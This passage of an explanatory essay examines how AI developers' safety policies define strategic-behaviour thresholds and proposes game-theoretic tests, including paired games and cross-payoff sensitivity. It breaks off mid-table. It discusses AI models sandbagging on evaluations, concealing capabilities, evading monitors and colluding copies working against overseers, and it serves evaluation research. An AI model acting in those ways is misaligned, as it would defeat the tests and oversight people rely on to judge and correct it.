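# Testing AI systems for strategic behaviour: definitions precise enough to trigger a capability threshold

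## Capability thresholds and the three kinds of test

Strategic behaviour, in the broad sense, is behaviour that takes account of what others will do, as when a chess player sets a trap. An AI system behaves strategically if it chooses its actions by considering how people or other AI systems will respond, what they want, and what they are likely to notice. Much of this is harmless, and some products, such as negotiating agents, need it. But the same ability could let a system hide a flaw from its overseers or deliberately do badly on a safety test. Several AI developers have therefore included something close to this ability in the policies that determine when a model needs stronger safeguards. They use different terms for it (instrumental reasoning, subterfuge, long-range autonomy), and none of them has yet defined it precisely enough for a tester to determine whether a new model has it.

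### How a threshold works

In a responsible scaling policy, also called a frontier safety policy, a company sets out in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do once a model has them. "Scaling" means making models more capable by training them with more computing power and data. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its policy to September of that year, and twelve such policies existed by the time METR published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

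Each policy centres on a set of if-then rules. If a model reaches a capability threshold, which is a level of ability fixed in advance, then the company must put the corresponding safeguards in place or make a new argument that the model is safe. The company has to be able to tell when a model has reached the threshold, but no one needs to predict when, or whether, that will happen.

Critical is the upper of two danger levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). One way for a model to reach it in cybersecurity is to find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them, with no human help. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule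 out Critical ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading laboratory committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave details on 18 August. The company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Some Astra training continued under the strictest security rules, but many other Astra workloads were on hold until more secure environments were available. A security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face was a second cause of the slowdown. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra*, OpenAI had concluded that Astra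 meets the threshold.

Even here the finding did not follow directly from test scores. OpenAI runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores chosen beforehand as a sign that a model may have reached a level. It can then consult experts and have human testers try to break the system, and it makes the final decision by "holistic judgment". Google similarly runs what it calls early warning evaluations, with alert thresholds meant to go off before a model can reach the critical level between two rounds of testing. Safety margins of this kind are hard to measure. Looking back on its first year, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain were never designed to establish the sixfold margin in scale that its policy required, and that it could not confidently predict such margins with its techniques.

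The "then" in an if-then commitment can also weaken over time. Anthropic had once committed to pausing training if its models became too capable for it to control, and Axios reported that it withdrew this commitment in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. When a model crosses a threshold, the current version calls for "a strong argument" that the danger is contained. Anthropic recommends that standard to the whole industry but does not promise to meet it unconditionally on its own. Safety engineers call this sort of argument a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. People disagree about whether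 such case-by-case arguments should replace fixed tests, but under either approach somebody has to decide when the argument is due.

### Capability and propensity

A capability is what a system can do when it tries, while a propensity is what it tends to do unprompted. For example, a locksmith has the capability to open the neighbours' front door but may have no propensity to do so.

Testers measure the two in nearly opposite ways. To find a capability, they try hard to draw it out of the model with prompts, tools, extra training and computing time, which is called elicitation. OpenAI tests with the most powerful settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolding (the software around a model that gives it tools and lets it work in steps). It still treats the result as a lower bound, because somebody may later find a better method. A clear success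 shows that the model has the capability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

A propensity test measures what a model does when nobody pushes it to misbehave, so testers have to sample situations and count how often it misbehaves. If a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 independent trials, the usual rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials) gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, a model that handles a million tasks a day would still misbehave in 3,000 of them. The bound also holds only for situations like those in the sample, which a capable model may be able to tell apart from real use.

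Developers mostly define their thresholds by capability, which is cautious because if a model cannot carry out sabotage, they don't need to determine whether it is inclined to. Propensity matters when they decide how to respond to a model that has crossed a threshold. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for instance, a model above the relevant level can still count as an acceptable risk if Google judges it very unlikely to have the propensities that would lead to significant harm. Anthropic lists evidence that models lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users as one part of the case a developer might make.

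OpenAI's wording is less consistent. It defines the category Undermining Safeguards as the "ability and propensity" of a model to act against the safeguards placed on it. Read strictly, this definition excludes a model that could sabotage its safeguards but that testers have never seen try. Yet the planned response, in the same table row, is to make the safety argument robust to the discovered "capability and/or propensity", which would cover a model with the ability alone.

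The distinction is harder to draw for strategic behaviour, because a model that conceals its ability to behave strategically is using that ability. A low score may mean that the model cannot do the task or that it deliberately underperformed.

### The current wording

Version 3.1 of Google's text, from April 2026, comes closest to naming strategic behaviour directly. It supplements the existing Critical Capability Levels, which are meant for severe harm, with Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but less than severe. One of the new levels is called Stealth and Situational Awareness. A model reaches it when its instrumental reasoning (working out which intermediate steps serve a goal) gives it enough stealth and situational awareness that, without further mitigations, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google describes situational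 awareness as the ability to discover and use relevant details of the deployment setting, and stealth as the ability to get round basic oversight mechanisms.

Those explanations help, since testers can set a model tasks of both kinds, but Google does not say what score a model must get to reach a level. It provides for alert thresholds at the critical levels and mentions none for the tracked ones. Once a model reaches the tracked level, Google will periodically assess misalignment risk, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. These assessments cover high-risk uses inside the company and can lead to safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. Google requires a safety case only at the critical levels.

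Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026, has a row for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Together these must make it plausible that the system, if directed towards sabotage deliberately or by accident, could irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. Reliance and access depend on how people use a model, so the same model could be above the threshold inside an AI company, where it helps to train its successors, but below it in a call centre. This definition makes sense as a description of risk, but it is awkward for a tester, who may have only the model. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on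 which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

The same document defines another threshold more exactly. Anthropic will treat its threshold for automated AI research as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. A footnote explains that if normal progress is a ninefold gain in a year, double the rate is about 81-fold. Critics can dispute specific numbers and wording here, which they can't do with "moderate capacity". Readers noticed, for example, that an earlier version could refer either to the progress of AI capabilities or to the productivity of researchers, and about five weeks later Anthropic settled on the former.

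OpenAI, by contrast, sets no threshold for strategic behaviour. Its 2025 framework reserves thresholds for three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The entries closest to strategic behaviour are in a second list, the Research Categories, which OpenAI describes as needing more work before anyone can measure them rigorously, or as dangerous mainly because they could undermine other safeguards. Long-range Autonomy is the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions without human direction, enough to realise a serious threat such as a cyberattack. Sandbagging is responding significantly differently in safety tests than under real conditions. Undermining Safeguards includes deception and collusion with oversight models.

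OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, defines three tiers for loss of control. In the lowest tier, a model deceives only in narrow scenarios with heavy prompting. In the middle tier, it can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. In the highest tier, monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that the model is evading human control. This is probably the best verbal scale of strategic danger in any of the policies. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, and attaches no scores to them.

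OpenAI may soon change all of its wording. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described OpenAI's August announcement as a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI itself said that it would "evolve" the framework and that it needed a broader approach that extends beyond it. In late September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework" to codify its new practices. OpenAI's November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, covers sandboxing, alignment testing and monitoring. The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework appears to remain in force, so the wording of any future threshold for strategic behaviour is still undecided.

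The European Union's text is the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. It is voluntary, and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, regards it as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models. The code lists long-horizon planning and strategising among the model capabilities that can give rise to large-scale risk, but sets no level for them. Its glossary is more useful, because a tester can at least check whether somebody has come to believe something false. The entry for deception covers "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others", including when a model detects an evaluation and underperforms. But deception is only one part of strategic behaviour, since a system can wait until nobody is watching without telling anyone anything.

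The table sets out the words on which a yes or no would turn, and the questions a tester would still have to answer.

| Text | Words with no stated test | What remains to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Stealth and Situational Awareness | "instrumental reasoning abilities", "enough", "basic oversight mechanisms", "cannot rule out" | Which facts about its setting the model must discover, and how often; which monitors count as basic; how much negative evidence is enough to rule the danger out |
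| Anthropic, misaligned systems | "moderate capacity", "subterfuge", "plausible" | Moderate compared with what; which acts count; how probable is plausible |
| OpenAI, Long-range Autonomy | "long-horizon", "without being directed by a human" | How many steps or hours; whether a goal that a person supplies counts as direction |
| OpenAI, Sandbagging | "significantly diverges", "real conditions" | How large a gap; how to observe real conditions without turning them into a test |
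| OpenAI, loss of control, middle tier | "reliably evade detection", "a variety of evaluation methods" | What success rate, against which methods |
| *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* | Long-horizon planning and strategising | The task, the opponents and the level |

### Five requirements for a trigger

OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the risk from it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Those criteria serve to decide which dangers deserve a threshold. Deciding whether a particular test can serve as the trigger takes a different list, and the policies contain most of the material for one:

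1. a link to a path to harm;
2. a score that rises with danger;
3. measurability with known error;
4. resistance to deliberate underperformance;
5. a decision rule fixed in advance.

Developers start from the link to harm. Google derives its critical levels by identifying the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow them. In a typical route for strategic behaviour, the model would work out that a monitor is watching, predict what the monitor will catch, and do the harmful thing where the monitor will miss it. Poker draws on some of the same abilities, but a poker score is not evidence of danger until somebody shows that models with better scores also do better against monitors.

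Requiring a score to rise with danger rules out some obvious candidates, such as the number of times testers catch a model deceiving them. In OpenAI's ladder, a model on the lowest tier deceives clumsily when prompted, while one on the middle tier evades detection. The number of deceptions caught could therefore fall as a model moves up a tier. A threshold based on that number would be misleading, because the more dangerous model would look safer.

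A test's error is known when there is one figure for how often it misses a model that is past the level and another for how often it flags a model that is not. OpenAI aims for evaluations with "high precision and high recall", but its framework gives no figure for either. Recall is the share of models past the level that the test flags, and precision is the share of flagged models that are past the level. OpenAI also notes that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them does not establish that it has.

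False alarms also accumulate. Suppose a test wrongly flags a model below the level 5% of the time, and a developer runs it on 20 successive versions that are all below the level. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. After a few false alarms, the developer will be tempted to explain away the next alarm. The error rate is also hard to estimate for strategic behaviour, because this requires cases with a known right answer, and nobody has a set of models whose strategic ability is undisputed. Testers can partly solve this by running the test on simple programs whose decision rules they wrote themselves.

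Resistance to sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, matters in tests for every dangerous capability, but it matters more for strategic ability. A model could have extensive knowledge of pathogens without being able to conceal it. But a model would use strategic ability itself to underperform on purpose, so the models most in need of detection are the best able to avoid it. Anthropic gives as one reason for making no guarantees that the technology "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". OpenAI proposes either elicitation that overcomes sandbagging or a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored without it. The second option assumes that testers can work out such a bound, which is most of the problem. A better test would make it hard for the model to identify which answer lowers its score.

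A developer should also set its decision rule before testing by writing down which tests it will run, how many times, what score counts, and what happens if the result is unclear. Current practice is looser. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and when a model sets off an alert, Google may move the alert threshold if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out one of its thresholds for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, required assessments "more subjective than we would like", and it published a report on the model's sabotage risk to avoid relying on those assessments alone.

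There is a real argument for loose thresholds, because models change faster than policies do, and a rule written a year ago may measure the wrong thing. Anthropic makes roughly this case for flexibility, but concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. A partial remedy is to decide in advance how to treat an unclear result, even where the test itself has to stay open. OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it. As a standing rule, that would make the developer bear the consequences of an unclear result.

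By this standard, the policies do well on the link to harm but poorly on nearly everything to do with measurement. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide, supplies exact definitions, but most of them have no connection to harm.

### A small game, and three families of criteria

A game in this sense has players, a set of actions for each player, and payoffs, which are numbers representing how good each outcome is for each player. Suppose an AI agent decides every morning whether a small coffee stall will trade at the market or at the station. A larger stall makes the same choice at the same time. In the table, the first number in each cell is the small stall's daily profit in hundreds of dollars, and the second is the large stall's.

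| | Large stall at the market | Large stall at the station |
|---|---|---|
| Small stall at the market | 2, 4 | 6, 2 |
| Small stall at the station | 3, 5 | 1, 1 |

The large stall earns more at the market wherever the small one goes (4 against 2 in the top row, 5 against 1 in the bottom). An agent running the small stall that sees this will expect the large stall at the market and will choose the station, for a profit of 3 instead of 2. That is its best response, the action with the highest expected payoff given what it expects the others to do. With the small stall at the station, the large stall would earn less by leaving the market. Each stall's choice is therefore a best response to the other's, and a set of choices with that property is called a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash.

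Suppose an agent ignores the rival's incentives and assumes the large stall is equally likely to be at the market or the station. It expects to earn an average of 4 at the market and 2 at the station, so it goes to the market, meets the large stall there, and earns 2.

In the second version, the city charges only the large stall a fee of $500 a day to trade at the market. The large stall's payoffs there drop from 4 and 5 to −1 and 0, so it moves to the station. The small stall's best response is now the market, where it earns a profit of 6, although none of its own payoffs has changed. The coin-toss agent also gets the right answer, the market, without considering its rival. A tester who used only this version would give both agents full marks. The tester can tell them apart only by running both versions and checking whether each agent's choice changes.

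The game also shows why closeness to equilibrium is a doubtful measure of danger. Suppose there is no fee, but the large stall's owner goes to the station every day out of habit. An agent that plays its equilibrium strategy will also go to the station and earn 1. An agent that has noticed the habit will go to the market and earn 6. The second agent is further from equilibrium but better at predicting its opponent.

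The candidate definitions of strategic behaviour fall into three families. Game-theoretic criteria measure whether, and how well, a system responds to other players' incentives in games with known payoffs. Behavioural criteria use more realistic scenarios. Testers run each scenario twice, changing one incentive, fact or belief, such as whether anyone is monitoring the system, and check whether the system's conduct changes too. Planning-horizon criteria measure how far ahead a system can work, either by the length of the tasks it completes (its time horizon) or by the number of future steps whose consequences affect its current choices.

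## Responding to other agents' incentives: a formal definition

Game theorists usually call an agent strategic if it forms beliefs about what other agents will do and then picks the action that is best for itself given those beliefs. An agent that follows a fixed rule, such as choosing at random, is nonstrategic. The same behaviour often fits both descriptions. For example, a player following the maxmax rule always picks the action with the highest possible payoff, without predicting what others will do. A player who believed that everyone would act so as to make that payoff possible, and who best-responded to this belief, would make the same choices in every game, so a tester could not tell the two apart by watching their choices. Reading an AI model's written reasoning might not settle the matter either, since the model could follow one rule and describe the other.

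*A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2020) avoids this problem by defining strategic behaviour without reference to beliefs, using only which payoffs a decision rule has to take into account. This is probably the most exact definition a tester could start from, though it was meant for models of human players and not for AI safety.

### The two conditions

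Wright and Leyton-Brown classify behavioural models as strategic or nonstrategic. A behavioural model is a function f that takes any game G and returns a probability for each of one agent's actions. The games have a finite number of agents and actions, and all agents choose once, at the same time. Because the classification applies to f across all games, a single choice is neither strategic nor nonstrategic. An agent that sends the small coffee stall to the station may have predicted the large stall's move, or it may send the stall there every day.

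A behavioural model is strategic if it is both other-responsive and dominance-responsive.

An agent is other-responsive if there are two games, G and G′, that differ only in the other agents' payoffs, and f(G) differs from f(G′). The agent's behaviour must then depend on those payoffs. The $500 fee on the large stall was a change of this kind.

The other condition concerns the agent's own payoffs. One action strictly dominates another if it pays the agent more whatever the others do, and an action is strictly dominant if it strictly dominates all the agent's other actions. A dominance-responsive agent behaves differently in any two games of the same size if the same action is strictly dominant in one and strictly dominated in the other. It doesn't have to play the dominant action, because Wright and Leyton-Brown wanted a condition that players who make mistakes could still meet. An example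 is a player who chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(λ × its expected payoff), where a higher λ means fewer mistakes. But they thought it unreasonable to call an agent strategic if it ignores its own payoffs.

The standard models of strategic play meet both conditions. Wright and Leyton-Brown prove this for Nash equilibrium and for several models of imperfect reasoning, including level-k reasoning at level 2 and above.

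### Elementary rules and the theorem

To best-respond, an agent must keep its own payoffs separate from the other agents' payoffs, which it needs to predict their actions. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore define a class of rules, called elementary rules, that cannot keep them separate. An elementary rule first gives each outcome a single score, φ, computed from everyone's payoffs in that outcome. It then chooses an action by applying a function h to the table of scores. The function h can be arbitrarily complicated.

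Many familiar rules are elementary. Maxmax and maxmin, which picks the action with the best worst case, both score each outcome by the agent's own payoff. An agent designed to maximise total payoff scores each outcome by the sum of all players' payoffs, and one designed for fairness uses the gap between the best-off and worst-off players.

Allowing only a single score would not be a real restriction without a further condition, because one number can encode two payoffs. An agent could record payoffs of 27 and 84 as 2874, by alternating their digits, and h could then recover both. Wright and Leyton-Brown call this smuggling. Their no-smuggling condition requires either that φ depend on only one player's payoff, or that for each player there be two outcomes that differ in that player's payoff but get the same score. Addition meets this condition, since a total of 7 could be 3 + 4 or 5 + 2.

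Their main result, Theorem 24, is that a dominance-responsive rule is strategic if and only if it is not elementary. For the proof, suppose that some elementary rule were strategic. If its φ depends only on the agent's own payoff, then changing the other agents' payoffs leaves every score unchanged, so the rule cannot be other-responsive. Otherwise φ gives the same score to two outcomes in which the agent's own payoffs differ. For example, if φ is the sum of the payoffs, it gives 3 to both (3, 0) and (1, 2), where the agent's payoff comes first. In one game, let action U lead to (3, 0) and action D to (1, 2), whatever the other player does. In a second game, swap the two outcomes. U is dominant in the first game and dominated in the second, so a dominance-responsive rule must behave differently. But every score in both games is 3, so the function h receives the same table and must return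 the same answer, which is a contradiction.

Conversely, a rule that is dominance-responsive but not strategic cannot be other-responsive. Its output therefore depends only on the agent's own payoffs, so it is an elementary rule that uses the agent's own payoff as the score.

The theorem classifies only dominance-responsive rules. Some other rules are neither strategic nor elementary. One of Wright and Leyton-Brown's examples is an agent that follows maxmax with some fixed probability and otherwise tries to maximise the total payoff.

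### Other uses of the word

Wright and Leyton-Brown note in a footnote that some writers call an agent strategic if it considers the effects of its own actions when working out how to do well for itself. This rival sense needs no second agent, and its opposite is being short-sighted rather than ignoring others. A model working alone that saves money early in a task because a later step will be expensive is strategic in this sense. Developers' policies mix the two senses. Stealth and subterfuge require somebody to hide from, but instrumental reasoning and long-range autonomy do not. A test based on other agents' payoffs therefore covers only part of what the policies describe.

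"Strategic" has other meanings in other fields. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (Zheng, Li and Beaver, 2026) surveys these uses and finds that economists and AI researchers often apply the word to situations where the parties' goals conflict, as did the political scientist Thomas Schelling. The paper itself uses it for how effectively a speaker's words serve the speaker's goals, and studies 3,325 questions and answers from cross-examinations in three American trials. In its opening example, a lawyer suggests that a flight attendant falsified an incident report, and she replies that a colleague once "corrected" one. Her reply may not be a lie, but it suggests a denial, and it helps her unless an inconsistency comes out later.

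Zheng and colleagues had people rate how much such answers helped and hurt the speaker, then had language models do the same. Larger models agreed more closely with the human ratings, while models trained for reasoning often did worse. These ratings capture skill, which Wright and Leyton-Brown's definition ignores, but the raters have to know what the speaker wants. In a courtroom, they can infer this from which side called the witness, but the testers of an AI system may be unsure of its aims.

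### The paired-games test

Wright and Leyton-Brown's definition leads directly to a black-box test, which uses only a system's choices. The system under test plays Row and chooses U or D. Column chooses L or R. Row's payoffs, listed first in each cell, are the same in both games.

| | Game 1: Column plays L | Game 1: Column plays R | Game 2: Column plays L | Game 2: Column plays R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
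| Row plays U | 4, 2 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Row plays D | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 2, 0 | 3, 2 |

Column always gets 2 from its dominant action (L in Game 1, R in Game 2) and 0 from the other. A Row player that predicts Column's choice will play U in Game 1, getting 4 instead of 2, and D in Game 2, getting 3 instead of 0.

A rule that uses only Row's payoffs must pick the same action in both games. Maxmax picks U, because Row's highest payoff, 4, is there. Maxmin picks D, because D's worst payoff is 2 and U's is 0. An agent that assumes Column is equally likely to play either action also picks D, because it expects 2.5 from D and 2 from U. In a May 2022 revision of their paper, Wright and Leyton-Brown use a pair of games built in the same way to prove that best-responding is other-responsive.

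To run the test on a language model, a tester would describe each game in a prompt, ask for a choice many times, and compare how often the model plays U in each game. The tester should also vary the story and the order of the actions, in case the model prefers whichever action comes first. A complete switch from U to D shows up within a few plays, but smaller shifts take many more to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about 390 plays of each game.

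A strategic agent can also fail to switch because it doubts that Column will act sensibly. Suppose Row thinks that Column plays its dominant action with probability p. In Game 1, U is worth 4p and D is worth 3 − p, so U is better only if p is above 0.6. In Game 2, D is better whenever p is above 0.4. If Row thinks p is 0.55, it will therefore choose D in both games, as a maxmin player would, even though it is best-responding to its beliefs about Column. Testers can reduce this problem by telling the model that Column is a program that always maximises its own payoff, or by raising the 2 to 200.

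### Hard cases

Suppose Row and Column are two copies of the same model, and each plays its part in the outcome with the highest total payoff. That total is 6 in Game 1, at U and L, and 5 in Game 2, at D and R. The Row copy therefore switches from U to D, as a best-responder would. It is still nonstrategic under the 2020 definition, because scoring outcomes by their sum is an elementary rule and the copy fails dominance-responsiveness.

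Another pair of games shows the failure. In the first, whatever Column does, U gives Row a payoff of 3 and Column 0, while D gives Row 1 and Column 4. U is dominant for Row, but the copy plays D because the total payoff is 5 instead of 3. In the second, Row's payoff from U falls to 0, so D becomes dominant. The copy plays D again, whereas a self-interested agent would have switched from U to D.

| Row's decision rule | Game 1 | Game 2 | Verdict under the 2020 definition |
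|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to Column's predicted move | U | D | Strategic |
| Maxmax | U | U | Nonstrategic |
| Maxmin | D | D | Nonstrategic |
| Best response to a random Column | D | D | Nonstrategic |
| Highest joint payoff | U | D | Nonstrategic |

This verdict is defensible in a theory of human behaviour but not in a safety threshold. Suppose one copy of a model writes code, another copy reviews it, and both work towards a shared aim against their overseers' wishes. The thresholds are meant to cover such collusion, so a definition should not exclude it on the grounds that neither copy is selfish. Whether testers can detect the collusion is a separate problem.

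An agent can predict its opponent perfectly and still count as nonstrategic. Suppose Row works out Column's move from Column's payoffs, then picks the action that gives the highest total against that move. In the extra pair of games, Row plays D both times, as the copies do, so it fails dominance-responsiveness.

One could reply that the tester has used the wrong payoffs. In game theory, a payoff should represent whatever the agent cares about, so the copies' payoff should be their joint total, and the overseer should be the other player. The tester could then test whether the team changes its behaviour when only the overseer's incentives change. This is a good fix if the tester knows who is on the team and what they want, but with a misaligned model the tester may know neither.

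Whether cooperating copies count as strategic also depends on small details of their rule. In the 2022 revision, Wright and Leyton-Brown replaced dominance-responsiveness with domination aversion, which requires the probability of playing an action to fall towards zero once some other action beats it by a large enough margin. They explain that requiring only some change of behaviour would admit odd rules, such as aiming for low payoffs. They then describe an agent that first checks whether any of its actions is dominated. If so, it chooses at random among the others. If not, it maximises the joint payoff. This agent meets the new conditions, so it counts as "weakly strategic". It behaves exactly like the copies in Games 1 and 2, where Row has no dominated action, so adding the check reverses the classification without changing the cooperation in those games.

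The maxmin player raises a different difficulty. It is dominance-responsive, but it never reacts to a change in the other player's payoffs, so it is nonstrategic however well it plays. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player that can randomise and chooses the strategy with the best worst case is playing its equilibrium strategy. A perfect player of two-person poker could therefore be nonstrategic. Wright and Leyton-Brown accept this, and point out that such a player would treat every game as if it were zero-sum. Similarly, a chess engine keeps defending against the strongest replies even if its opponent secretly wants to lose.

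A threshold for dangerous ability cannot treat a maxmin player as safe, because an attacker that prepares for the best possible defender is at least as worrying as one that counts on a lazy defender. Overseers can take some comfort in the fact that a maxmin player does not adjust its behaviour to what they want.

Some of these problems go away if testers use the definition to measure capability rather than propensity. A behavioural model describes what an agent does, and a single language model can follow many rules depending on its prompt. The tester can instruct it to earn as many points as possible for itself, against an opponent that is doing the same. A model that would normally cooperate with its copy, or play safe, should then switch from U to D if it can. But the test relies on the model to follow the instruction, and a model could hide its capability by playing D twice.

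### Some pair and every pair

A single pair of games is enough to establish other-responsiveness, so an agent that ignored everyone else's payoffs except when one of them was exactly 7 would qualify. Almost any language model would qualify too, because changing a number in a prompt nearly always shifts its output probabilities slightly, whether or not the model understands the game. For the same reason, a language model would almost never behave identically in two different games, so it would also meet the 2020 version of dominance-responsiveness. Taken literally, the definition would cause small, old models that nobody worries about to trigger the threshold.

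Testing also cannot rule out other-responsiveness. Finding one pair with a real difference confirms it, but there are infinitely many pairs and a tester can check only some of them. If a model does not switch in any of 300 independently sampled pairs, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it switches in fewer than 1% of pairs sampled the same way. It may still switch in other kinds of games. For example, a model might respond to its opponent's incentives only when more than 1,000 points are at stake, and the tester might never have offered more than 100.

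Dominance-responsiveness has the opposite problem. It must hold for every relevant pair, so a single failure refutes it and no finite number of successes can confirm it. An agent that best-responded in every game except one such pair would count as nonstrategic under the 2020 wording. The 2022 wording is more forgiving because it concerns only actions that lose by a large enough margin.

A usable trigger needs to replace "some" and "every" with a rate. Testers could fix a way of generating pairs of games in which the best response changes between the two games, and score a model by the share of pairs in which it gives the best response both times. A perfect best-responder scores 100%. An agent that tosses a coin scores 25% on average, and would get ten pairs in a row right about once in a million attempts. An agent that looks only at its own payoffs and doesn't randomise scores 0%, because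 it plays the same action in both games and is wrong in one. Testers can check the scoring by writing these agents as short programs. They should also include the joint-payoff rule, which will get many pairs right, because its score shows how well a model can do through cooperative motives alone.

The score depends on which games the testers generate, so a developer would also have to fix the choice of games in advance. The link between the score and harm would still be unproven.

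### A component that was supposed to be nonstrategic

If testing cannot exclude strategic behaviour, perhaps designers can build a system that is incapable of it. Researchers who predict human play have tried this, and their first attempt failed. GameNet, a neural network from 2016, predicts how people act in games they play only once. One part was meant to represent nonstrategic play, and another added rounds of reasoning about the other player, but GameNet predicted play best without the reasoning part. This could mean that people do not reason about each other in such games, or that the supposedly nonstrategic part already captured such reasoning.

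d'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2026) prove in *ElementaryNet* that the nonstrategic part was at least able to respond to the opponent's incentives. They give parameters for a small network of this type that make it best-respond, with some noise, to a maxmax opponent. The network finds the action that could bring the opponent its highest payoff, discards its own payoffs against the opponent's other actions, and favours its best response to the action it found. It would play U with 88% probability in Game 1 and D with 95% probability in Game 2.

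The replacement, ElementaryNet, combines the two players' payoffs in each outcome into one weighted sum before the rest of the network can use them. It can mix several such calculations, each with its own weights. Wright and Leyton-Brown showed that a mixture of elementary rules is still nonstrategic. Training therefore cannot teach ElementaryNet to best-respond to an opponent that reliably chooses actions that are dominant by a wide margin.

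d’Eon and colleagues compared the networks on 26,553 choices that people had made in 366 games. With a reasoning part attached, ElementaryNet predicted these choices as well as GameNet did, to within statistical error. Without one, it did worse than a simple baseline model that combines random play with some strategic reasoning. People do seem to reason about each other, then, and GameNet's odd result is easier to understand if its first part had learned to do the same. Its accuracy had given no sign of this.

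The experiments are also evidence against using other-responsiveness alone as a trigger. When d'Eon and colleagues restricted ElementaryNet's nonstrategic part to the player's own payoffs, its predictions became much worse. Many people apparently respond to other players' payoffs without predicting what those players will do, perhaps because they care about fairness or the total payoff. Language models learn from human writing and may well have learned to do the same. A model that changes its action when its opponent's payoffs change has therefore not necessarily predicted what the opponent will do.

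ElementaryNet is guaranteed to be nonstrategic because its architecture contains a bottleneck. General language models have no comparable bottleneck, so developers cannot use this method to prove that a new model is nonstrategic. The theory also covers only games in which all players move once and at the same time, and ElementaryNet handles only two players. D'Eon and colleagues expect that games with several moves, chance or hidden information will require new definitions of nonstrategic behaviour, and a model under human oversight faces all three. Wright and Leyton-Brown's definition classifies agents only as strategic or nonstrategic, and they do not know whether agents can be nonstrategic to different degrees in some sense other than the number of steps of reasoning they perform.

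## Measuring depth of reasoning when actions are continuous

The paired-games test offers an agent two actions and checks whether it switches between them. This check doesn't work for an agent that sets prices, chooses output or bids in an auction, because it has thousands of possible actions. A language model will often name two different prices even if nothing in the game has changed, so counting every difference as a switch would flag almost any model. Requiring the exact best response is too strict, because a model that produces 33.9 units where 34 would be ideal has probably understood its rival. The tester needs to measure how far the action moves and in which direction.

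Cross-payoff sensitivity measures depth of reasoning when actions are continuous. It is the change in an agent's average action divided by the change in a quantity that affects only a rival's payoff, such as the rival's costs. An agent that ignores its rivals' incentives has a sensitivity of zero. In some games, the exact value also indicates how many steps of reasoning about the rival the agent used to choose its action.

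### Two firms and a rise in costs

The standard example in economics is the Cournot duopoly. Two firms make the same product, and each chooses its output, q₁ or q₂, without seeing the other's choice. The price is 120 − q₁ − q₂ dollars, and each unit costs either firm $30 to make, so firm 1's profit is (90 − q₁ − q₂) × q₁. For a given q₂, this is highest at q₁ = (90 − q₂)/2, which is firm 1's best response. Firm 2's best response has the same form. In the Nash equilibrium, both firms produce 30 units.

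Now suppose firm 2's unit cost rises to $42. Firm 1's formula stays the same, but firm 2's best response becomes (78 − q₁)/2. How firm 1 reacts depends on its depth of reasoning. In the level-k model, a level-0 firm ignores its rival, and each higher-level firm best-responds to a rival one level below it. If a level-0 firm always produces 30 units, the output at each higher level is the best response to the other firm's output one row up.

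| Level | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Firm 1's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 1 | (90 − 30)/2 = 30 | (78 − 30)/2 = 24 | 0 |
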